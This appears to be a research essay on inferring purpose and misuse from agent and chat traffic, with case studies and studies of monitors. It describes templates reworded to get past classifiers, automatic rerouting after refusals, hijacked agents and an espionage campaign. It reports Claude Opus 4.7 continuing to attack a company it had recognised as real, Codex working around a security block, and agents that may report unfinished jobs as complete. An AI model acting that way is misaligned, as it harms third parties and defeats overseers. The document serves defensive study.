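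*PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested 27 models on writing prompts for subagents and found that shared background was especially easy to mishandle, because it belongs to several roles, not just the one whose task looks most closely related. The purpose of a job is this kind of background. A prompt that omits it still looks clean and complete, so neither the subagent nor a monitor has any sign that something is missing.

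Sometimes a stated reason is passed along, but a model rewrites it first. Hu passed statements marked "unverified" through ordinary summarizers and through models that compress notes for an agent's memory. The summarizers dropped the warning in 10% to 13% of outputs, and the memory compressors did so in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. When a summarizer and a compressor worked in sequence, three downstream monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, even though nobody had tried to deceive them. They approved 0% to 5% when the warning was intact. The models were small, and a better summarizer lowered approval somewhat, but it stayed above 40%.

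Restrictions can weaken as well. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines several ways this happens, including a summary that turns a requirement to stop into a caveat, and a handoff that replaces one person's duty to approve with an optional check by the next agent. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) notes that models also add unsupported information to the queries they delegate, although single agents do this too. A monitor may therefore read a confident statement of purpose that no person made. The encyclopedia entry on speech acts mentions a sleep-talker who says "I hereby promise" and has promised nothing. A generated sentence about permission can be empty in the same way, and it would then be unfair to punish the customer for a false statement.

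The third possibility is that someone writes the reason once, in a standing prompt, and the harness repeats it with every job. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes subagents that each have an independent persona and a dedicated system prompt. A standing line such as "configuration audits" may have been accurate when its author wrote it, but it accompanies every later job, whatever that job is. Within one account, the line appears in every session, legitimate or not, so its likelihood ratio for telling those sessions apart is exactly 1. It can still help distinguish accounts, to the extent that honest and dishonest customers write different prompts.

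A standing prompt also affects how the model responds. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that such prompts mostly make a model more or less cautious overall, and do less to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A prompt that makes the model consider each task afresh may do better. When Meguimtsop and Acuna told models to state first whether a request would facilitate misconduct, refusals of improper requests rose from 58% to 87%, while refusals of proper ones rose only from 2% to 6%. But those requests contained the evidence of misconduct, and a bare port scan gives the model very little to consider.

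Methods that infer intent from text depend on the same evidence. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) includes a grader that reads a conversation and rates the intent behind the last user message as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious. One example of unclear intent is a request for code to recover the user's own account, which could also be used to break into someone else's. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that safety classifiers improve when their training includes the user's intent. Neither method can recover a reason that the harness left out, and most subagent instructions in security work would probably be rated unclear.

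### What an honest tester loses

In a chat, a tester who meets a refusal can reword the question, add an explanation or do the task by hand. Campbell and colleagues argue that an agent in the same position either gets help or fails, perhaps silently, and may then report the job as complete while the system remains exposed. This is a prediction, since they didn't test agents. It is worrying because defenders in their data met refusals most often in the work they needed most, at 43.8% for strengthening systems against attack and 34.3% for analyzing malicious software.

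The lack of a stated purpose can count against a request. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models handle biological research prompts, includes a set that models should refuse. The conditions for that set include a high-risk organism or toxin, a request to optimize a harmful property, and the absence of any defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic framing. Treating missing framing as a warning sign is reasonable for prompts that people write, but not for agent traffic, which usually lacks an explanation anyway.

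The obvious remedy is to supply the explanation separately. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined four agent harnesses in the OpenClaw family and found that none gives the model a stable user identity or a list of the user's permissions. The study then supplied that information to ten leading models in 135 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair made the same request, but the user's permissions or the source of the instruction differed, so the model had to act in one and decline in the other.

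Without the added information, the two halves of each pair looked identical, and the models got both right in 5.8% of pairs, by chance. With the information, they got both right in 49% of pairs, but they still failed to carry out 37% of the authorized requests. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive, as a security tester's material nearly always is.

Dropping the stated reason for a job can also harm the tester's client. The Brightwell administrator wanted the order system to keep running, and a subagent that never receives that condition may choose a test that stops it. Hu recommends that harnesses carry authorization as structured data attached to the claim, along with a record of whether anyone has verified it. Harnesses could carry a job's purpose and limits the same way, which would at least keep summaries from omitting them. An intruder could fill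 in these fields as easily, so they would be much more useful alongside something hard to fake, such as a verified credential.

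## Follow-up messages and emotional register

People can prepare a false reason before they open a chat, but follow-up messages are harder to prepare because they depend on answers the person hasn't seen yet. Follow-ups also show which part of an answer the person wanted, which can be more informative than the first question.

### What a second message adds

Suppose four people ask a chatbot how attackers get in through a remote login service. All four get the same answer about guessed passwords, stolen keys and outdated software. Their next messages, also invented, differ:

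| Second message | Most likely sender | Who else might send it |
|---|---|---|
| "Why doesn't the server just lock them out after ten tries?" | A curious person or a student | An intruder who has just met a lockout |
| "Ours does lock people out. Which log shows the failed attempts?" | An administrator | An intruder who wants to erase the log |
| "Would you rate that as high or medium severity in a report?" | A hired tester | Hardly anyone |
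| "How do I space out the guesses so the lockout never triggers?" | An intruder | A hired tester who is imitating one |

The first message is a request for an explanation, which curious people, students and professionals all make often. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the most common specific request was to understand existing code or behavior, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for creating new code. A "why" question is therefore mild evidence against an immediate plan to cause harm, but it does little to show whether the person is a learner or a practitioner.

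The second and fourth messages both narrow the goal. Narrowing is normal in honest work, so a provider learns more from its direction than from the narrowing itself. The administrator moves towards a record of past attempts, while the last sender moves towards avoiding detection. The severity question may be the best evidence of the four because, as with repair instructions, an intruder gains almost nothing from the answer. An intruder could still ask it just to look respectable, but few would think of it.

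Corrections can show knowledge of a system. Someone who replies "no, we moved the database behind the firewall in May" knows something a stranger wouldn't, but so does an intruder who has spent a week inside the network. A correction of the goal ("I meant how to stop it") is easier to fake, although it commits the person to asking for a particular kind of answer.

It is hard to say how common such messages are. *WildReward* (2026) used a model to sort 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat. About 82% were neutral, meaning they expressed no feedback on the previous answer, and 17% were negative. Most of the neutral ones were unrelated new requests, and only about 11% of all follow-ups were neutral questions about the previous answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted WildChat follow-ups into different categories and found that about 43% were renewed attempts at an earlier request.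 Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onward. These results differ partly because of definitions, since a rephrased question may or may not count as feedback.

Automatic labeling adds errors. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in whole conversations, it found 36% of the cases, and 61% of the messages it flagged were in fact feedback. Two human annotators agreed fairly well. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and current models are surely better, but a provider would need to measure their labeling accuracy before relying on counts of corrections or complaints.

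### Reactions to a refusal

Refusals annoy people whatever their reasons for asking. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants each saw 18 responses, a mix of correct answers, wrong answers and, for most groups, refusals. Participants liked the correct answers best and preferred even wrong answers to refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate. Adding an explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. These refusals cited missing or conflicting information, so people might react differently to refusals on safety grounds.

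*WildReward* also found that users complained when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. A complaint after a refusal probably has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an honest user has at least as much reason to complain as a dishonest one. Thanks may be slightly more suspicious than complaints. Liu and colleagues found that messages that led to praise were a little more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise models for complying with improper requests. In one of their two datasets, many of the prompts that led to such praise were attempts to get a model to break its rules. Most thanks, though, are not a sign of bad intent.

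After a refusal, the information a person adds is a more useful signal of intent than how annoyed they sound. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues studied this in *Useless but Safe?* (2026), using 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as asking how to impersonate a celebrity on Instagram for a marketing course. A program chose the type of follow-up, and a model wrote it. Some follow-ups clarified the purpose by justifying the request, asking again in light of that purpose, or moving to a related topic. Others only pushed back, rephrased the request or gave a filler reply such as "I see, okay".

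The researchers ran 5,970 conversations on 14 models. They measured how much of a checklist of harmless, useful information each model provided, and rated its most harmful response from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as harmful. Averaging their published results over the models gives:

| Condition | Useful information provided | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, purpose not stated | 24% | 1.7 |
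| Single answer, purpose stated at the start | 53% | 2.1 |
| Conversation without clarification | 35% | 2.4 |
| Conversation with clarification | 60% | 3.2 |

Both scores tend to rise with the length of a conversation, because the first adds up information from every response and the second takes the worst response. The fairest comparison is therefore between the last two rows, which have the same mix of lengths. Clarification added 25 points of useful information and 0.8 points of harm. The increase in harm varied a lot between models. Compared with the first answer, harm in conversations with clarification rose by 0.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.4 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

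The experiment shows what honest users lose when a model ignores their follow-ups. Every simulated user was honest by design, so the results don't establish whether clarifications separate honest users from dishonest ones. Someone who really wanted to impersonate a celebrity could also mention a marketing course, and the added harm in the last row suggests that some models would help that person too.

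People can also react to a refusal by going quiet. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who, in mid-October 2025, asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, and the user paused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on clearly the same campaign, with most of the same lines of attack. The operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

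A reviewer who saw only the refusal and the silence might have concluded that the user had given up. The user's next actions were far better evidence of intent, but OpenAI learned of them only because the user came back and described them. Providers can't count on users to do this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such operators may use different companies' models at different stages of their work.

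The same problem affects honest work, where how people use an answer is often the clearest sign of its purpose. Baumann and colleagues linked coding sessions to the files that developers later committed, which was possible because the developers had agreed to publish both. They found that 59% of agent-written code survived. A provider normally learns how an answer was used only if a later message or tool result shows it.

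### OpenAI's tests on long and separate conversations

Some messages are worrying only in light of earlier ones. A question about the height of a bridge is ordinary by itself, but not after a message about wanting to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) reports on training ChatGPT to make this connection in conversations involving suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

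Within one conversation, the model has the earlier messages and learns to take them into account. For separate conversations, OpenAI added "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. The company reports these improvements:

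| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The tests used difficult conversations that OpenAI designed to resemble high-risk situations. The percentages describe the change in how often the model gave the intended safe response, such as calming the person down, withholding a dangerous detail or pointing to help. They measure only indirectly whether the model recognized anyone's intent, because a model could also give more safe responses by becoming more cautious with everyone.

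OpenAI partly checked for this and found that users in ordinary chats had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about quality, but it doesn't measure the false-positive rate, and an average preference could hide a small number of badly misjudged users.

The post doesn't give starting rates or the number of test conversations. If the gains are relative, a 50% improvement could mean going from 10% safe responses to 15%, or from 60% to 90%. For the same reason, the 52% and 16% gains for harm to others don't show that the method works better across conversations than within them.

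In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves more attention, since a mistake in a summary could affect how the model treats someone in a later conversation that doesn't include the original.

These risks arise in chat, and the results may not carry over to cyber misuse. OpenAI mentions cyber safety only as an area it may explore. People in distress often let it show, and some hope that someone will notice, but intruders have good reason to hide signs of their intent. Cyber requests are also harder to interpret because many have both legitimate and harmful uses. Finally, the method needs earlier messages in which a person revealed something, and many agent runs have none.

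### Anger, urgency and other moods

Most of the anger in traffic to a model is probably about the model. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that developers who examined leaked source code for Claude Code found a simple text search that flags swearing, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating". Alex Kim, an independent developer who analyzed the code, considers this a measure of product health that shows whether frustration goes up or down between releases. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that a signal collected for one purpose can end up being used for others. If this one were used to detect misuse, a buggy release would make thousands of customers look more dangerous.

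Other moods are also weak evidence of intent. An administrator whose server is under attack writes urgently and fearfully, and so might a criminal whose access is about to expire. Politeness is partly a matter of upbringing and takes no effort. Boasting is different because it usually contains a claim. "I've been in their payroll system since March" would be strong evidence of wrongdoing if true, whatever its tone, though people who boast also exaggerate.

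*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions. To decide whether a user is pushing back, its judging model must consider the agent's latest step as well as the message's tone. A terse "no, the other file" is a correction even though it expresses no anger.

Software also misjudges emotion, and does so more often for some people than for others. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion classifiers on Los Angeles tweets in General American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). For tweets with many AAVE features, they used the judgments of African American annotators who speak the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly labeled 25% of the General American tweets without anger as angry, compared with 60% of such tweets in AAVE. Across the GPT and BERT models they tested, the rate of this error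 was more than twice as high for AAVE as for General American English.

Profanity explains part of the difference. Speakers of the dialect often use it for emphasis or in fun, but the classifiers and annotators from outside the community treated it as a sign of anger. The study relied on 875 labeled tweets from 2010 to 2014 and only three annotators who spoke the dialect, and requests about server settings contain less emotion than tweets do. The exact rates may not apply to chat, but the direction of the error probably does.

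A hypothetical example shows how such errors would affect a misuse monitor. Suppose 10% of misusers and 5% of legitimate users are actually angry, so anger has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a classifier detects 90% of that anger.

| False anger rate | Misusers flagged | Legitimate users flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31.5% | 28.3% | 1.11 |
| 60% | 63.0% | 61.5% | 1.02 |

The flag is nearly worthless for both groups, but it flags more than twice as many legitimate users in the second. People who write in a second language, or whose disability affects how they phrase things, could face similar errors. Someone who leaves out "please" because politeness works differently in their first language may seem curt, and an autistic user's directness may seem hostile. Dorn and colleagues did not test either of these populations, so the size of any effect is unknown.

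Distress, even when read accurately, is not evidence of intent to harm others. "They fired me and I can't stop crying" describes a state of mind and contains nothing that would suggest a threat to others, such as a target, a method or preparations. A person can be both distressed and dangerous, but a provider needs separate evidence for each because the right responses differ.

OpenAI's work on distress aims to support users. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach the model to recognize distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose someone whom the company may notify if its systems and reviewers detect a serious concern. Neither measure would stop an intruder,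 and suspending the account of a fired employee who only sounded desperate would cut that person off from help without protecting anyone.

### Retries, plans and approvals in a pipeline

In an agent run, a second request often looks like persistence but comes from a default setting. Google's client library for Python automatically retries temporary errors up to four times, with waits that start at about a second and are capped at a minute, according to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*. Strands Agents' *Retry Strategies*, the documentation for an agent framework, describes adding random variation to the waits so that many clients don't all return at once. An irregular pause before a retry is therefore not a sign that someone hesitated.

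Those rules handle technical errors, but harnesses can also respond to refusals automatically. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how customers can have a declined request sent straight to another Claude model. With one setting, Anthropic's servers do this within a single call. For about an hour afterwards, they may send later requests in that conversation directly to the second model, so the first cannot refuse again. Anthropic's documentation also advises developers to reset the context automatically after a refusal. After these automatic responses, the provider sees the same request again or a fresh context with no mention of the refusal, whereas in a chat it would see whether the person explained, complained or left.

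A monitor that treated every resubmission as an attempt to get around the safeguards would flag customers who were following the documentation. Security companies would be affected most. Anthropic warns that benign cybersecurity work can trigger refusals, and it does not list cyber among the categories where it reports few false positives. Anthropic can recognize retries made by its own servers, and its client software attaches a header to the requests it handles. Retries that customers program themselves would be harder to distinguish from probing.

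A person may still react later by editing the harness. Suppose a developer finds that a third of last night's jobs met refusals, and changes "exploit the flaw" to "verify the flaw" in the template. This edit is equivalent to rephrasing a question in a chat and just as ambiguous, since the developer may have found more accurate wording or a way past the classifier. The change is visible only when two sessions are compared, so a monitor that reads one session at a time will miss it.

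An orchestrator's follow-ups can look much like a person's. After the Brightwell port scan, it might write, "Port 3306 is open. Test whether it accepts a login without a password." In a chat, this message would narrow the goal and suggest what interested the person. The orchestrator would probably send the same instruction about any server with that port open. The instruction reflects a plan, which may be well worth examining, but it reveals no curiosity, worry or impatience.

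Some pipelines include people, often only to approve a stage, as the operators did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. An approval such as "Yes, go on" gives almost no evidence of purpose, but a refusal may give more. *SWE-WhatIf* counts refusing a tool call as a rejection of the agent's work, and a refusal also shows a limit that the person wants to keep. If the Brightwell administrator blocks a heavy load test at noon, they are probably worried about the order system. An intruder might block the same test because it would attract attention, so the reason matters, but approval buttons rarely come with a field for it.

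Polite or urgent wording written by a model is very weak evidence about the person behind it. A developer may put "URGENT" in a template, believing it makes models work harder, so the word appears on even trivial jobs. When an orchestrator writes "please could you carefully check", the courtesy comes from its training and its prompt. Models can easily generate hesitation too. The simulated users of Zheng, Morgan and colleagues produced lines like "Hmm, let me think about how I want to phrase this", and in a sample of their messages, 82% were rated as natural by a majority of human annotators.

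A model may pass on something that a person wrote. "The client needs the site back by six" might be the administrator's own condition, which an orchestrator copied into a subagent's instructions. The provider can't tell from the tone whether a person wrote it, but it can check whether the agent avoids steps that would keep the site down past six.

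## What actions and tool results reveal about purpose

When a chatbot explains how to close a database port, the provider seldom learns whether anyone closed it. The provider often does learn this from an agent run, because the trace shows which system the agent acted on, what data came back and what the agent did next. Agent traffic contains fewer of the user's words than a chat but much more evidence of what was done. That evidence can also be hard to interpret, because people with very different purposes often take the same steps.

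### Inferring a goal from actions

Researchers call this kind of inference plan recognition. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) describes how people understand another person's actions by inferring that person's goal and organizing the actions into a plan.

*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) distinguishes "intended" recognition, where the observer can assume that people arrange their actions to make their purpose clear, from "keyhole" recognition, where the observer can't assume this. Conversation is mostly the intended kind. *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers' Plans* (Israel and Sidner, 1981) notes that speakers may just state a goal and expect the listener to respond in a way that meets it. The Brightwell administrator did something similar by mentioning the insurer. An agent run is closer to the keyhole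 case, since nobody writes tool calls to inform the provider.

Kautz gives an example with four possible plans: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a check. Someone who gets a gun may be planning to hunt or to rob a bank, and someone who goes to a bank may be planning to rob it or to cash a check. If one person does both, robbery is the simplest explanation, because a single plan covers both actions. But this assumes that both actions belong to the same plan, and people do cash checks on the way to hunting trips. The same assumption is risky in agent traffic, where one session can contain several tasks with different goals. Kautz's logic also doesn't account for how common each plan is, even though hunters with bank accounts vastly outnumber bank robbers. He considers the ability to use such information a major strength of probabilistic methods.

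Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, applied plan recognition to computer intrusion. They gave a program a small library of plans for a hacker with three possible goals: theft, vandalism and "info". Reconnaissance is a step towards all three, so an observer who sees only that step can't rule any of them out. Later steps are more informative because gaining administrator rights fits only theft and changing a web page fits only vandalism.

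The program can also infer steps that nobody observed. If a hacker gains administrator rights without any visible break-in, a break-in must have happened unseen, because the library requires one. Deleted event logs imply that someone cleaned up. When the program observed only a break-in and deleted logs, and allowed for up to three hidden actions, it found nine sequences that fit, with theft and vandalism equally likely.

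A model provider faces the same problem, because it doesn't see what a user does by hand or with another company's model. An agent run that starts inside a database may follow a hidden break-in or an employee's ordinary login. Geib and Goldman's library contains only a hacker's plans, so it can't represent the employee. A provider would need to add innocent plans and give them much higher starting odds. *Detecting and tracking hostile plans in the Hats world* addresses a problem of this kind, in which hostile agents operate covertly among a large population of harmless ones.

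Language models can recognize plans without a hand-written library, but their results are uneven. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of possible goals (about 14 on average) and a random subset of the actions in a plan. They compared the models with an older method that scores each goal by the share of its landmarks (actions that every plan for that goal must include) found among the observed actions.

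| Share of actions observed | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 44% | 47% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 36% | 45% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 45% | 79% |

The percentages show how often the true goal was among those that the method ranked joint first. This makes the models look better than they are when they have little evidence, because they rank more goals joint first. Given 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B ranked an average of 4.9 goals joint first, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method.

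GPT-4o was no better at identifying the goal when it saw the whole plan than when it saw a tenth of it, apparently because it relied on what usually happens in such situations and made little use of the observed actions. A monitor with this weakness would gain nothing from a longer trace. Newer models may not have this weakness, but the tests were easier than real traffic because they used artificial problems such as stacking blocks and routing trucks, the list of possible goals was complete, and every reported action had really happened.

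### Maintenance or theft at Brightwell Dental

The scan of the Brightwell server found an open database port, password login and outdated encryption. These results are equally useful to someone who wants to repair the server and someone who wants to steal from it. The next steps, invented here, are more informative:

| Later action | Fits better with | Who else might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Close the database port and repeat the scan | Maintenance | An intruder shutting out rivals |
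| Save a copy of the settings before changing them | Maintenance | An intruder who wants to avoid a noticeable crash |
| List all accounts and pick out the most powerful | Theft | An administrator reviewing access for the insurer |
| Log in with a password found on another machine | Theft | A hired tester |
| Copy and compress the customer table | Either | |
| Send the copy to an outside address | Theft | An off-site backup service |
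| Delete login records | Theft | A scheduled clean-up |

Several of the theft rows match steps in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. According to MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, the operators used Claude Code to find accounts with high privileges, log in with stolen credentials and gather extracted data in one place before removing it.

Theft would explain the last three rows together, but so would an ordinary nightly job that copies the database, sends the copy to off-site storage and deletes old logs. The details of the actions are better evidence than their names. Deleting logs more than 90 days old is routine, while deleting only the last hour's is hard to explain innocently. Sending the copy to a server that appears nowhere else in the company's traffic is more suspicious than sending it to the usual storage service.

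A missing repair means little in this case because the administrator's harness only lists weak settings, so even a legitimate run fixes nothing. Hired testers are even harder to classify because their job involves much of what a thief would do. They usually stop earlier and take less, but the decisive difference is that they have permission, which their actions can't prove.

### What 832 banned accounts did

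The largest published study of such actions, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts, and the researchers chose those with enough detail to classify. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue mentioned above. ATT&CK groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a system or avoiding detection. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

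Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the actor, and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences |

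Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added the factors together instead, to keep incomplete cases visible. In two of their examples, multiplication would give a score of zero to an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working attack tool while experimenting, and to someone with clear malicious intent who builds malware but has no known victim.

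Because the score is a sum of its parts, a high score also doesn't prove bad intent. Suppose the inexperienced user, who meant no harm, gets 5 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact. The total of 55 is above the average of 46.8 for the banned accounts. The score measures how concerning a case is, which is useful for deciding what to investigate first.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. For example, 560 of them (67%) developed malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or moving from one compromised system to others in the same network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, nearly 10 points above the overall mean, and lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique.

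Lateral movement is a plausible marker of high risk because it normally happens after a break-in, when there is a real victim, whereas someone who asks for malware may never use it. Other techniques that imply access to a live system, such as dumping stored credentials and archiving collected data, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts. Widespread tactics such as avoiding detection, which 84% of the accounts used, were about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts.

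The link is probably also partly built into the score, since working inside a victim's network tends to raise the impact rating. Guru and colleagues checked for this kind of circularity with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking of accounts hardly changed. Removing impact the same way would show how much of the 10-point difference remains.

The number of techniques was a much weaker guide. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The account behind the espionage campaign scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to software the operators built around Claude Code to chain the steps together with little human input.

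Work inside networks is also becoming more common among less skilled actors. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise. Account discovery, the search for valid accounts inside a compromised system, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. As more intruders work inside networks, such activity will become less useful for identifying the most dangerous ones. It could still become more useful for distinguishing intruders from legitimate users if legitimate use doesn't grow as fast.

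The study can't provide that comparison because it includes no legitimate accounts. If 0.1% of legitimate security customers had an agent move through a network in this way, lateral movement would have a likelihood ratio of 65. If 6.5% did, the ratio would be 1, and lateral movement would provide no evidence of intent. The second figure is conceivable for a group that includes many penetration testers.

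The absence of lateral movement is weak evidence against misuse, because 93.5% of the banned accounts showed none. Even if no legitimate customer ever moved laterally, the likelihood ratio for its absence would be 0.935, so odds of misuse of 1 to 10,000 would fall only to about 1 to 10,700.

### Does the interface matter?

Guru and colleagues found no sign that the most dangerous users among the banned accounts preferred agents, even though agents automate more of the work and record less of the user's own explanation. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, so using an agent didn't distinguish an account from the others. Accounts that used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

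This finding is a serious challenge to any policy that treats agent users as more suspicious than chat users, and it suggests that a provider should pay more attention to what an account does than to the product it uses. The finding is somewhat surprising because the vulnerability part of the score gives the most points to the API and coding tools. Either the interface accounts for few of those points, or the chat-only accounts made up for them elsewhere.

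The comparison has less statistical power than the total of 832 accounts suggests. If 80% of them misused Claude Code, at most about 166 did not, and these were split between chat, the API and combinations of the two. With groups that small, a real difference could easily go undetected.

The 80% figure also does not show that Claude Code attracts misuse, because that would require knowing what share of all customers use it. The selection method may have raised the figure too, since an agent's detailed record of actions makes an account easier to classify.

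The biggest limitation is that Anthropic had already caught all of these accounts. The roughly 670 that misused Claude Code could be nearly all such accounts or only a tenth of them, and the data would look the same. The study therefore compares how risky the detected accounts were, but it can't show whether misuse is much easier to hide in agent traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers more recent cases but has the same limitation, because it describes operations that the company disrupted.

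### Ordinary agents that look like intruders

Evidence from security companies partly fills the gap on legitimate use. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of data from June 2026 on Windows computers running its security software. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor set off rules designed to catch intruders. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the blocked activity involved access to credentials and 28.8% involved running code in suspicious ways.

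The flagged actions often had a mundane purpose. Software that decrypted saved browser data triggered the most common credential alert. In the case Sophos describes, an add-on for coding agents did this to automate a browser session, which Sophos considers almost certainly harmless. Another rule, more than five years old, detected a style of command formatting that malware authors used as a mild disguise, and coding agents now format commands in a similar way.

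Codex also set off alerts while trying to download Python from its official website. After the security software blocked one Windows tool, the agent tried variations for about ten minutes and then switched to another tool. Sophos notes that this persistence used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. Harmless agents now routinely behave this way, so persistence is much weaker evidence of intent.

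These data don't give a false-positive rate, because the percentages are shares of the alerts and Sophos doesn't report how many machines ran agents without triggering any. Sophos also couldn't establish the purpose in every case. When Cursor tried to make a script run every time a computer started, the file name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos didn't have the script's contents. Sophos describes the change as small so far and the analysis as a first pass.

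Sophos still recommends keeping some of the rules, because decrypting saved passwords is risky whoever does it. This is reasonable for security software, which can block an action without accusing anyone. A provider that wants to ban an account for misuse needs better evidence of purpose.

The Hacker News (2026) also reports that attackers can hijack a legitimate user's agent by feeding it malicious input. The agent then does something harmful that the user never wanted. Even a provider that interprets the agent's actions correctly would identify the attacker's purpose rather than the user's, and could punish the user as a result.

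Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a computer where innocent and hostile activity happened at the same time. A developer was using Codex to build two web applications and, later, to investigate signs of an intrusion. At least two sets of attackers were also active on the machine, and one had installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner.

When Codex checked whether one of the developer's applications was responding, the command looked like an attacker's search for local services. Huntress's analysts distinguished the agent's commands from the attackers' by reading the Codex session and chat logs. The logs recorded the developer asking for help with the applications and complaining that the computer's fans were loud. The noise turned out to be a symptom of the mining program. Huntress calls this context "essential" for telling the two sets of commands apart.

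A provider would also have had those chat messages. In this case, a small amount of human text explained many ambiguous actions. If a scheduled harness had sent the same commands, the provider would not have had the complaint about the fans to help explain them.

Even a full session sometimes leaves the purpose uncertain. The security company Elastic examined a Claude Code session from July 23, 2026, in which commands logged in to a web application, collected spending figures, made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet and set it to stay available after a restart. An intruder or a developer who wanted to check a dashboard from elsewhere might do all of this. Elastic recommends keeping the serious alerts, reconstructing the full session and recording both explanations when the evidence supports both. A monitor that must return a single verdict cannot record both explanations,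 and tests of monitors need to allow for cases without a clear answer.

### When the returned data helps

Tool results can narrow the possible purposes because they show whose system the agent has reached. In the original Brightwell trace, the login banner named the company but was weak evidence by itself. If a later result from the same harness contained the name of an unrelated hospital, that would be more informative, since a Brightwell administrator has no obvious reason to be on the hospital's system. The name matters because it conflicts with what the provider already knows about the job. If the user were a security firm with hundreds of clients, the hospital could be another client.

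Personal records such as names, addresses and card numbers suggest that the agent has reached a live system and that people could be harmed. They don't show that the user is a thief, because backups and repairs involve the same records. The amount of data and what the agent does next help distinguish theft from legitimate work. A hired security tester can usually prove a flaw with one or two records, so copying 40,000 needs another explanation.

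It can be hard to tell whether a target system is real. Security tests often use invented companies with convincing websites, employees and data, so realistic details alone don't make a target real. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the opposite mistake, treating a real target as fictional. Claude models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a closed environment, and their instructions said they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access anyway, and three real organizations were affected.

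In one test, the fictional company's name matched a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run, the model eventually identified the system as real but continued. A provider checking whether the company in the instructions matched the company in the results would have found a misleading match.

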